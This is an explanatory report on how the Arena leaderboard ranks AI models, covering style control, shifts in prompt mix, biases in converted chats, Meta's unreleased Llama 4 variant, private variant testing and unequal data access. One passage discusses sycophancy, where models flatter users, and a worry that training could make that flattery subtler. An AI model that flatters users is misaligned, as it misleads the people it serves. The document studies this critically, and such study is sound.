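| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time, rose "substantially" after the adjustment for style. Its rank on all prompts stayed at sixth, but three of the four models that had shared that place with it dropped below it, including both "mini" models.

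LMSYS also tried adjusting for length and formatting separately. Adjusting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus only from 16th to 14th, while adjusting for formatting alone moved it to eighth. Llama 3.1 405B also gained from the formatting adjustment but not from the length one. So these models had lost votes mainly because their answers were plainly formatted. Grok-2-mini dropped to 15th under either adjustment alone and to 18th under both.

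### Is style a bias or part of quality?

One argument for calling voters' preference for long, formatted answers a bias is that companies can exploit it. Training a model to write more and use more bullet points is easier than training it to be right more often, and either could raise its score on the unadjusted table. A visitor who can't check a proof or a medical claim can still see that one answer is longer and neatly laid out, and may take this as a sign of competence. LMSYS cites earlier studies that found hints of such a preference. Formatting is also useless to some people who read the rankings, such as programmers whose software processes the answers.

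However, most people want a readable answer. Numbered steps help someone who is repairing a boiler. An answer that deals with both halves of a question is usually longer than one that deals with only the first, and voters can reasonably prefer it. Arena's visitors also vote without knowing which model wrote which answer, so there should be a good reason for overruling them. LMSYS accepted that people care about style as well as content, and offered the second table to show the two effects separately.

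The adjustment discounts length whether it comes from padding or thoroughness. The adjusted table therefore probably ranks thorough models too low, while the unadjusted one probably ranks long-winded models too high. The adjusted table still seems the better guide for somebody who wants correct answers and will read them carefully, because it removes the easiest way of winning votes without being right. The unadjusted votes may be closer to what somebody choosing an assistant to chat with wants to know. Arena's main rival also uses a form of style control, as described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

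### What style control leaves in

The votes come from ordinary use rather than an experiment, so a feature's weight can include the effect of anything that tends to accompany that feature. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes the answer longer. If the explanation also makes the answer better, the length weight includes some of the reasoning's effect on votes.

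LMSYS's own figures show something similar. When LMSYS adjusted only for formatting, the weight for lists was 0.111. When it also adjusted for length, that weight fell to 0.031. Most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contained them. Some of the preference for length could, in turn, be a preference for something nobody has measured. LMSYS hoped to settle this with randomized trials, which could, for instance, show voters the same content at different lengths.

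The original four style terms omit tone. Chen and colleagues used a Google model to sort answers by tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive, and also counted emoji. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some visitors type "Roast me" and want the model to play along. When Chen and colleagues added tone and emoji to the style terms, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

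Those win rates probably exaggerate the effect of tone because they aren't adjusted for which models wrote the cheerful answers. In the full fit, a very positive tone had a weight of 0.029, about an eighth of the weight for length, and the weight for emoji was almost zero. Small weights can still matter when a few points separate the leading models.

Flattery is harder to adjust for. A reply that praises a bad business plan can be short, plain and only mildly positive in tone, so all of these adjustments might miss it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025) reports that OpenAI tried to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by scoring answers for it and using the scores in GPT-5's training. On OpenAI's test, the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, and the reasoning version scored lower still. If voters enjoy flattery,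 GPT-5 lost some votes because of this training, and style control did not restore them. Mowshowitz worries that penalizing obvious flattery while still rewarding the effective kind will produce models that flatter more subtly. That would make flattery even harder to adjust for statistically.

On 26 August 2025, five days before the market's check time, Arena added GPT-5 to its search leaderboard, which compares models that look things up on the web. Arena had noticed that style influenced votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it set the search leaderboard's default back to the plain Bradley-Terry method while it studied the difference. For the last days of August, the text leaderboard therefore showed style-adjusted scores by default, while the search leaderboard showed unadjusted ones. Arena has since released the history of its leaderboards as a public dataset,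 which includes text, vision, search and document scores with and without style control.

### The same gap in November 2026

On 24 November 2026, DeFi Rate listed Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 1539, although Arena's default table had shown 1527 two days earlier. DeFi Rate's scores for the other two leading Google models were also higher than those on Arena's default page.

| AI model | Default table, 22 November | DeFi Rate, 24 November | Difference |
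|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | 1539 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | 1528 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1512 | 1523 | 11 |

The article doesn't name the setting next to the scores, but the markets it covers use the text leaderboard with style control removed. The gap almost certainly comes from this different setting rather than from new votes. LLM Reference, a site that copies Arena's published data, recorded Carbon at 1527.5 in the default table of 28 October, and the score was still 1527 on 22 November. After barely moving in almost four weeks, it is very unlikely to have jumped by 12 points in the next two days.

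Scores can only be compared within one table, so the 12-point difference does not mean that Carbon is better without style control. Carbon led Argon by seven points in the default table and by 11 in the table without style control, which suggests that voters gave Carbon a little extra credit for length or formatting. Google held the first three places in both tables, so the setting that had decided the August 2025 market did not affect which company was ahead.

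It could still decide a question about the score itself. Struct lists a market on whether Anthropic's next Claude Mythos model on the leaderboard will start with at least 1530 points. Carbon would have met that threshold in only one of the two tables.

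## How Arena's change of May 2026 altered the prompts and votes behind the ranking

On 12 May 2026 Arena began counting votes from direct chats in its rankings. In a direct chat, a visitor picks one model by name and talks to it. Since March, Arena had been turning 10% of these sessions into battles. Partway through the conversation, the visitor gets answers from two randomly drawn models instead of one from the chosen model, and votes between them.

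The extra votes narrow the confidence intervals and settle new models' ranks sooner. They also change the mix of prompts that people vote on. Prompts from converted chats tend to be longer and harder, more of them involve coding or following instructions, and they continue an existing conversation. Arena also planned to add the votes from March to May gradually over the following month, so a model's score could move in June because of votes cast in April.

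Converted chats produce no ties, because the visitor either picks an answer or skips the vote, and Arena discards the skips. Leaving out ties widens the gaps between scores, as it does in the version of Arena's table that excludes them. If 45 out of 100 people prefer model A, 35 prefer model B and 20 can't decide, A's score is 35 points higher than B's when those 20 vote for a tie and 44 points higher when they skip.

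### Two biases in the converted chats

Arena found that voters in converted chats favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. For instance, if someone has been chatting with a Claude model, another Anthropic model has an advantage in the battle that follows.

Arena corrects for these biases in the same way as for style, by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

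P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + style terms + λd + κs))

Model A is the one on the left. The variable d is 1 in a converted chat and 0 in an ordinary battle, so λ (lambda) is the bonus for being on the left in a converted chat. The variable s is 1 if only A comes from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise, so κ (kappa) is the bonus for coming from that company. Arena has published the names of these two terms but not their coding, so the coding here is an assumption, though the obvious one. The fit can separate the company bonus from the models' strengths because the software draws the models at random, so each model sometimes continues a chat that a rival's model began.

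The company bias affects the ranking more than the position bias does. If each model appears on the left half the time, the position bias helps every model equally and only makes the differences between them harder to detect. The company bias helps companies whose models people often choose for direct chat. Suppose two models from companies X and Y are equally good, but X's models wrote the earlier turns in 40% of converted chats and Y's in 10%. If the bonus is 50 points, then without a correction X's model would win about 52% of their battles in converted chats and seem 15 points better.

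The correction may also remove some real preference. A person who chose a Claude model may like how Anthropic's models write, and so would have voted for one in a fresh battle too. But without the correction, a company could gain points just by being popular, which is a flaw in a blind test.

### An example in which only the prompt mix changes

The new terms don't adjust for the prompts themselves, and neither does Arena's reweighting of battles.

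If model A beats model B on 60% of coding prompts but loses to it on 55% of all other prompts, which model leads overall depends only on the share of prompts that are about coding.

| Share of coding prompts | A's wins in 1,000 battles | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 495 | B, by 3 points |
| 33⅓% | 500 | Neither |
| 40% | 510 | A, by 7 points |

Suppose coding makes up 30% of the prompts in ordinary battles and 50% in converted chats. B leads while fewer than one vote in six comes from a converted chat, and A leads above that share, even though the models and voters' opinions of them stay the same.

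### Category boards with different leaders

Arena publishes separate rankings for many kinds of prompt, including coding, mathematics, creative writing and long conversations. The categories overlap, since a coding prompt can also be classed as a hard prompt. On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking and the software and IT ranking, but Claude Fable 5.2 led the creative writing ranking.

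| AI model | Overall | Creative writing | Software and IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Muse Wonder | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 1 | Below 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 10 | 11 | 5 |

Software and IT accounted for about 33% of all votes and creative writing for about 16%. Fable 5.2 trailed Carbon by 25 points overall but led it by seven in creative writing. If the overall gap is roughly an average of the gaps on creative and other prompts, creative writing would have to make up about four-fifths of the votes for Fable 5.2 to tie Carbon, so a modest change in the mix would not have put it first. Its lead in creative writing is also uncertain. If a sixth of Fable 5.2's votes were on creative prompts, it had fewer than 900 such votes, and its creative writing score would be uncertain by more than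 20 points either way.

The mix of prompts can matter much more when two models have close scores. In November 2025 Arena launched a category called Expert, for the hardest prompts from expert users. According to the guide website Local AI Master, it makes up 5.5% of prompts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models' scores on general and expert prompts, using data from 1 December 2025. On general prompts, xAI's Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 1465 to 1460. On expert prompts, Opus 4.5 led by 1545 to 1440, a gap at which it should win about 65% of battles. If the general scores cover all prompts, raising the share of expert prompts from 5.5% to about 10% would have tied the two models.

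LMArena also found that models that reason before answering gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts relative to general ones, while other models lost nine. But Opus 4.5 gained more without its extended reasoning (85 points) than with it (about 52).

Arena introduced categories for occupations, such as software and IT, alongside its Expert category. These narrow rankings are more informative for a lawyer or an accountant than the overall ranking, provided they have enough votes. In December 2025, one small category on Arena's site had 52,096 votes spread over 178 models. The leader, a Baidu model, had 179 votes, a score of 1503 plus or minus 47, and a rank spread of 1 to 38.

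### A ranking for each prompt

Ranking models on a rare kind of prompt takes a great many votes. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) gives the example of SQL, a language for querying databases. A stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, and to get them Arena would have to spend months collecting about a million votes in total.

The paper's solution is to train a language model on past votes to read a prompt and produce a Bradley-Terry strength for every competing model on that prompt. A single prompt could never collect enough votes of its own, because people almost never reuse a prompt across different pairs of models, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes. The trained model can produce strengths even for a prompt that nobody has voted on, because it has learned from votes on similar ones. It can also rank the competing models on a set of prompts, such as last month's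 requests from a company's own staff.

Ranking models separately by type of prompt makes the ranks less precise. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) estimates how rankings vary with the type of prompt, using about 140,000 Arena comparisons, and gives a confidence interval for each model's rank. The intervals are wide for most models, and many of the apparent differences could be due to chance. The dataset came from the spring and summer of 2025. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the Arena team used it to compare conversations before and after a redesign of the site on 27 May 2025, since a new page layout might affect what people type.

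### SEAL Showdown and its voters

Scale AI's rival leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, already worked much like Arena's converted chats when it opened in September 2025. People talk to a model of their choice in Scale's chat application, which sometimes offers them a blind comparison between that model and an opponent. They can decline before they see the answers. Scale AI adds a constant and a term for the model already in the conversation to the Bradley-Terry formula. These resemble Arena's two new terms, except that Arena's company term covers all of a company's models.

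On 20 September 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat led Showdown with 1113 points. Claude Opus 4.1 had 1094 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1060, which was only the seventh-highest score. Arena disagreed. Its default table in mid-October had Gemini 2.5 Pro first and Opus 4.1 second. The disagreement persisted as votes accumulated, and in November 2026 Arena still had Opus 4.1 in 92nd place and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95th, well above GPT-5 Chat in 126th. (GPT-5 Chat is a different variant from the GPT-5 with high reasoning that led Arena's default table in August 2025.)

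Scale's version of style control could be part of the explanation. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on Showdown. Adjusting for length alone moved it to fourth, because its answers were unusually long. But Arena's default table also adjusts for length, so that can't be the whole explanation. Scale also adjusts for loading time, which isn't among Arena's four style terms. Users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. Adjusting for loading time alone put GPT-5 Chat first and Gemini second.

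Showdown's prompts also differed from Arena's. Most were everyday questions, chat and writing requests, while coding made up 12.4% and reasoning problems 4%. Arena's share of software and IT prompts is more than twice Showdown's share of coding prompts, although the two companies define their categories differently and the figures are a year apart.

Showdown verifies its users and allows each only one account. Their median age was 31, 32% were in Asia and 25% in North America, and almost 89% had at least some college education. Users with fewer than 20 battles each accounted for 95% of all battles. Arena's votes have been more concentrated. The most active 1% of its voters cast 22% of the votes in the data from 2023 and 2024 described next.

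It matters who these people are. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that people's professions affected what they asked for and which models they preferred. People in science and engineering mostly wanted help solving problems, while lawyers often wanted drafts. Scale Labs says the data included 108,176 prompts from Showdown's comparisons and 583,043 from ordinary chats. Scale took each user's latest job title from their resume, and a language model sorted the titles into 12 professions. Scale's users aren't a random sample of the public either, since Scale has their resumes.

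### Have voters become harder to please?

Voters could change their standards even if the models and prompts stayed the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines Arena's votes from May 2023 to August 2024 for this change. It includes only the 1,260,967 votes, on 2,231 pairs, from battles between models that stay fixed, such as dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic, or models whose makers have published the underlying files. If people judge the same pair differently a few months later, the models can't be the reason.

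They tracked the share of votes for "both are bad". It averaged 17.1% and, for the same pair of models, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

People might have started asking harder questions, or stricter voters might have replaced the early enthusiasts. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested both possibilities by repeating the comparison on narrower sets of votes.

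| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| Same pair of models | 1.71 points |
| Same pair, adjusted for the prompt's language, content and difficulty | 1.63 points |
| Same pair, easy one-message prompts in English | 1.30 points |
| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 points |
| Same voter and same pair, more than a month apart | 2.30 points |
| Voters' first recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 points |

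The rise within individual voters is the best evidence that people became stricter, because a change in who was voting can't produce it. Newcomers were also stricter from their first vote than earlier newcomers had been, presumably because they had used better AI elsewhere. Seeing a single strong model didn't seem to make voters stricter, since they were no harsher in their next battle.

The study has some weak points. It identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a whole office. The data don't include the text of the prompts, so the study adjusts for difficulty and content using labels instead of comparing votes on identical questions. Votes of "both are bad" can become more common either because people demand more or because they have learned to spot mistakes, and the votes don't show which. The data end in August 2024, and standards may have levelled off since then.

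Higher standards did not change which model people preferred. From January to August 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 percentage points, but the stronger model's share of decisive votes, those that chose one of the answers, stayed flat. The ranking should therefore keep its order, but the gaps between models can shrink. For example, if the stronger model always wins two-thirds of decisive votes and all other votes count as ties, it leads by about 83 rating points when 70% of votes are decisive, but by only about 66 when 56% are. Converted chats avoid this effect because a dissatisfied visitor can only pick an answer or skip.

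The share of "both are bad" votes is, however, a poor measure of progress. It was 19.4% across all battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though models had improved so much that a typical one from the later month would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from the earlier month. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest keeping some old models in the battles as a fixed reference. They also estimated the general drift from pairs of other models. Subtracting it reduced the average monthly rise in the share for 18 heavily tested models from 1.40 points to 0.19.

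### Do volunteers' prompts represent real use?

Arena's prompts are real in the sense that people write them for themselves and then read the answers. This is especially true of converted chats, because those visitors came to talk to a model rather than to judge two. Many people use the battle page, by contrast, to test models with riddles or trick questions they would never need answered.

But all of them are still visitors to a website for comparing AI models. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, describes Arena's users as a large community of model enthusiasts. He quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who warned in the spring of 2025 that such leaderboards are skewed towards uses unlike those of ordinary products. Zuckerberg had a motive to say this, since Meta's released model had ranked low, but the point is reasonable. An employee with a confidential contract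 to summarize probably won't paste it into a site that shares conversations with AI companies. Arena's limit on repeated prompts also moves the mix of prompts away from actual use.

The ranking also mostly reflects easier requests, because only about one prompt in eighteen comes from the Expert category. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk that draws on Arena's data, Gostev (2026) argues that models still often fail to satisfy expert users, even as benchmark scores keep rising.

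Scale AI concludes that Showdown's data closely reflect real use. Yet Showdown and Arena rank different models first, so they can't both be accurate samples of the same population's requests and preferences. Polling firms correct for unrepresentative samples by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. A leaderboard could do the same with prompts, but only if its publisher knew the right proportions, and a software company, a law firm and a school would each give different ones.

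## How Llama 4 reached the top of Arena with a version that was not released

A model's rank also depends on which version of it the maker enters. On 5 April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and the larger Maverick, for anyone to download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an Arena score of 1417 for Maverick but credited the score to "an experimental chat version".

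That score put Maverick second on the text leaderboard, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o. This would have been remarkable for a model that companies can run on their own computers, because its main rivals were closed. But people who read Meta's documentation soon noticed that the version on Arena was not the one they could download. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), the fine print described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality".

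### From second place to 32nd

In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, Arena complained that Meta should have been more open about having tuned its entrant to please human voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to test the downloadable version, and said it would update its policies.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that in these battles the experimental version consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. In the separate table with style control, it ranked fifth instead of second, with a score of 1307. The downloadable Maverick ranked only 32nd on 12 April, although many of the models around it had nearly the same score.

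A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He said the uneven quality people were seeing came from services that had not finished setting the models up. Unfinished setup may explain some bad answers, but it can't explain the high score on Arena, which belonged to a different version.

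Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving on bad terms, but his account matches Meta's own fine print about Arena.

The Verge judged that Meta had not explicitly broken Arena's rules. But Arena wrote a few weeks later that it had always published results only for publicly available models. The experimental Maverick was not publicly available, so Arena either mistook it for the released model or failed to apply its own rule.

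The rules are now more specific. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), in its 30 April 2026 version, allows a company to have a model listed up to two weeks before its release. The company must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The April policy also let companies choose the system prompt for public models, meaning the standing instructions a model reads before the user's request. By October, Arena had removed that sentence from the policy.

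### Why the best of several scores is too high

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 unreleased Meta models on Arena in March 2025, just before Llama 4 launched. If a company tests many variants and publishes only the best score, that score will be too high on average, even if all the variants are equally good.

Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants on Arena, and each score has a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of 5 points. Gemini 4 Carbon's interval of ±10 in November 2026 corresponds to a standard error of about 5. Some of the ten scores will be too high and some too low, and the company publishes the highest.

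To find the expected error in that score, measure every error in standard errors and assume that it follows the normal curve. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one error is below x. The highest of ten independent errors is below x only if all ten are, which has probability Φ(x)¹⁰. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the highest error, and averaging x over that density gives its expected value:

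E[highest of 10] = ∫ x × 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

Here φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at x, and the integral runs over all x. With a standard error of 5 points, the published score will be 1.54 × 5 = 7.7 points too high on average. It will be too low only if all ten scores are too low, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

| Variants tested | Expected gain in standard errors | Gain with a standard error of 5 points |
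|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 |

The first few extra variants add the most points. Going from one variant to ten adds 7.7 points, slightly more than Carbon's lead over Argon in November 2026. Going from ten to fifty adds only 3.5 more.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the same formula to 4,676 Arena battles. With 27 variants, the expected gain was 56, 45 or 32 points, depending on how the evaluation was set up. These gains are large because each model has few battles, which makes its standard error large. The median new model on the live leaderboard had 3,464 votes at launch, which would make its standard error about 6 points and the expected gain from 27 variants about 12 points.

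The top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high even without private testing, because a model is more likely to come first if it has been lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 13 increases in the leading score on benchmark leaderboards for this effect. The median increase was 0.8 percentage points, and seven were smaller than the estimated inflation from luck.

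### Luck and tuning

Real variants are rarely equally good. A company might train one to write longer answers and another to be more cheerful, and Arena's voters might really prefer one of them. Choosing the highest-scoring variant then selects for both luck and quality (or at least what voters like).

Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, and the standard error is still 5. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(12² + 5²) = 13 points, and the best of ten would score on average 1.54 × 13 = 20 points above the company's average variant. About 17 of those points (144/169 of the total) are real, and the other three are luck that new votes on the chosen variant would remove.

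So if a rival's variants are ten points better on average but it tests only one, it can expect to finish ten points behind at first and seven points behind in the long run. Singh and colleagues show the same reversal with two simulated families of models.

Luck played at most a small part in Llama 4's rank. With the usual number of votes, choosing the top scorer from 27 equally good variants would have gained Meta ten or twelve points, which could be worth several places in a crowded table but hardly thirty. The style of the published battles and Meta's description of the model suggest that the rank came from tuning. Meta then released a different version, so people who downloaded Maverick didn't get the model that voters had liked.

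Arena defended private testing in a statement quoted by The Decoder, calling it "a positive thing" if the tests help models suit millions of people's preferences. Arena also points out that AI companies compare many variants internally anyway, and that testing them on its site gives the public some influence over which ones they release. This defence is reasonable if the company releases the winning variant and readers take the score as a measure of what Arena's voters like. It is weaker if readers take the score as a measure of general ability, because a company can raise its score by changing the tone and layout of answers.

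### Who tested variants, and who knew they could

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the most detailed outside study of Arena. It combines about two million battles with leaderboard records from January 2024 to April 2025, and covers 243 models from 42 providers. The paper discloses that eight of its 13 authors worked for Cohere, which makes models that compete on Arena.

Arena doesn't publish the names of the companies behind anonymous models, so for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. They attributed a model to a company if it repeatedly named that company. This method can make mistakes, since AI models are sometimes wrong about their own origin. They found 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from academic laboratories. Meta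 had another 16 on the vision leaderboard, for a total of 43. Arena didn't dispute these counts in its reply to the paper, though the abstract of the conference version attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" instead of naming Meta.

The sample did not cover earlier months, but Singh and colleagues see signs of the same practice in November 2024. An experimental Gemini model reached first place on 14 November, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o replaced it on the 20th, and another Gemini model replaced ChatGPT-4o on the 21st. Google could hardly have developed a new model in a week, so it had probably been testing several at once.

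The paper said Arena had an "unstated policy" that let only favoured companies test many variants. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024) did state that companies could test unreleased models anonymously, but the charge of poor disclosure is still justified. Arena promised in its reply that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that companies could test several variants, which suggests that the existing version didn't. The Cohere researchers learned of the practice only in November 2024, when they asked Arena why one of their models appeared in so few battles.

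The charge of favouritism is harder to sustain. Arena said that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they developed more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But at least four of Cohere's were experiments for this study, which its researchers ran after learning that such tests were possible. Equal access does little to help a university laboratory that doesn't know it can submit models for these tests.

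Since it was amended in mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* has explicitly allowed every company to test several variants. This makes the rule fairer, but a company with forty variants to test still has an advantage over one with a single finished model. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a public limit, such as three variants at a time, and to publish every score permanently, but Arena has done neither. A company can still withdraw a private variant before the test ends, and Arena shares the results only with that company.

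### How large the gain was

Singh and colleagues estimated by simulation that privately testing 20 variants would add about 50 points. (Their summary of findings gives about 100 points for ten variants, which doesn't match the main text.) Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation only drew random numbers around 1200, so its result depended entirely on the spread Singh and colleagues chose. Arena ran its own simulation with identical variants and found an effect about a tenth as large as they claimed. Its public reply gives a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

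Arena's figure of 11 points is close to the 11.2 in the table above, and it is a fair estimate of the gain from luck. It leaves out any gain from choosing a better model, because the simulated variants were identical. For selecting the best of 20 variants to add 50 points, their measured scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than chance alone would produce at 3,000 votes each. Most of that gain would therefore come from real differences between the variants. The two simulations differ mainly in how much variation they assume between a company's variants, and neither measured this.

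"The Leaderboard Illusion" provides a little evidence that a company can raise its score by testing several versions and publishing only the best result. In March 2025, researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, since a gap of up to about 30 points would have been unsurprising with so few votes. But it doesn't refute the paper, because a company that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from that noise. With intervals this wide, the higher-scoring of two identical copies is expected to score about six points too high.

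The researchers also entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is only slightly larger than the roughly 34 points that chance could explain, so it suggests a real difference, but the size of that difference is very uncertain. It is still unknown how much a large company typically gains by choosing among its final candidates.

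### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Private variants also give a company data. Each battle sends a visitor's prompt to two models, and a company that runs its own model receives the prompt. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Companies whose models run on someone else's servers had to ask Arena for data, and could get only 20% of the battles involving their models.

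Singh and colleagues estimate that 61.4% of all the data went to the makers of proprietary models, which nobody else can download. This includes 20.4% for OpenAI and 19.2% for Google. Makers of models with downloadable files received 29.7%, and makers of fully open-source models, who publish more than the finished files, received 8.9%.

Arena objected that the paper put open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the paper's 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the other downloadable models brings the paper's total to 38.6%. Even Arena's figure leaves 59.1% for proprietary models, so the paper's main finding still holds.

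Proprietary models made up about half of the 243, so the split is less lopsided than it first appears. On average, a proprietary model received about 1.7 times as much data as an open one, though some received far more. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of all battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka's. Arena replied that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for visitors. That is sensible for a website, but it gives the leading companies more data to help them stay ahead. The current policy of roughly equal chances still allows exceptions for the visitors' experience and the "integrity" of the leaderboard.

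To find out how much training on Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained a small Cohere model three times, changing only how much of the training data came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model.

| Arena's share of the training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
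|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the score on MMLU's academic questions fell slightly. Training on the Arena data therefore seems to have made the model better at answering Arena-style prompts without making it more knowledgeable.

Arena rightly objected that the 112% doesn't apply to the leaderboard, because ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes. The paper notes that model rankings on ArenaHard correlate 98.6% with those on Arena, but a test can rank ordinary models well and still exaggerate the progress of a model trained on similar prompts. Taken at face value, the increase would be worth more than 200 points on Arena's scale, and it is hard to believe that human voters would have awarded that many.

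The weaker claim, that the data help, is much more plausible. Visitors repeat themselves, so one month's prompts partly predict the next month's. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A company can also learn which topics and languages are becoming more common and adjust its training without copying any prompts.

Arena promised in mid-2025 to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from 1 July, though not all the prompts. Under its current policy, it promises only "portions" of the data, which makes charges like those in the paper harder to check.

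### Models that stopped appearing in battles

Singh and colleagues' last criticism is about the models Arena had retired. They found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while Arena's published code listed only 47 as retired. Those 205 included 80% of the proprietary models, 87.8% of the downloadable ones and 89% of the fully open-source ones.

A retired model keeps its old results, which can distort the ranking if the prompts change. The paper shows this with four invented models and two kinds of task. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first kind, but only 20% of the time on the second. Early battles mostly use the first kind and later ones the second. If D retires halfway through, B keeps its early wins and avoids the later losses, so B is ranked too high and D too low. In a second simulation, with seven models, too few pairs of models were compared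 directly, and the ranking put four of the models in the wrong order.

These simulations show that retiring models can cause errors, but not how large the errors are on Arena. The second problem is probably mild there, because each new model is compared with older ones before they retire, which indirectly links even models that were never compared directly. The first problem is more serious for an old open model than for the current leaders, which are still compared with each other on current prompts. In its reply, Arena didn't dispute the number of retired models. It promised to mark them, and has kept a public list since 15 June 2025.

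### The preliminary tag

Arena's main answer to the charge of selective publication was that new votes make the effect disappear. It proposed labelling a score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes after its release, but only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Since 18 September 2025, Arena has instead labelled any model it tested anonymously before release "preliminary" until the model has "enough fresh votes", however many variants the company tried. Arena doesn't say how many votes are enough.

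Arena seems to keep the votes from before the release and add the new ones to them. If so, the part of the score that was due to luck shrinks gradually. Suppose the chosen variant had 4,000 votes when it was released, and its score was 7.7 points too high because it was picked as the highest scorer of ten. New votes don't have this bias, so the excess falls in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. After another 4,000 votes, it would be about 3.9 points.

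| Fresh votes after release | Expected excess from luck |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 points |
| 2,000 | 5.1 |
| 4,000 | 3.9 |
| 12,000 | 1.9 |
| 36,000 | 0.8 |

The 2,000 votes in Arena's original proposal would remove only a third of the excess. Discarding all votes from before the release would remove it at once, but the confidence interval would be wider until enough new votes arrived. If the old votes were kept, the excess would fall below two points in about two weeks at Argon's pace in mid-November 2026, about 6,400 votes a week, but would never do so at Carbon's pace.

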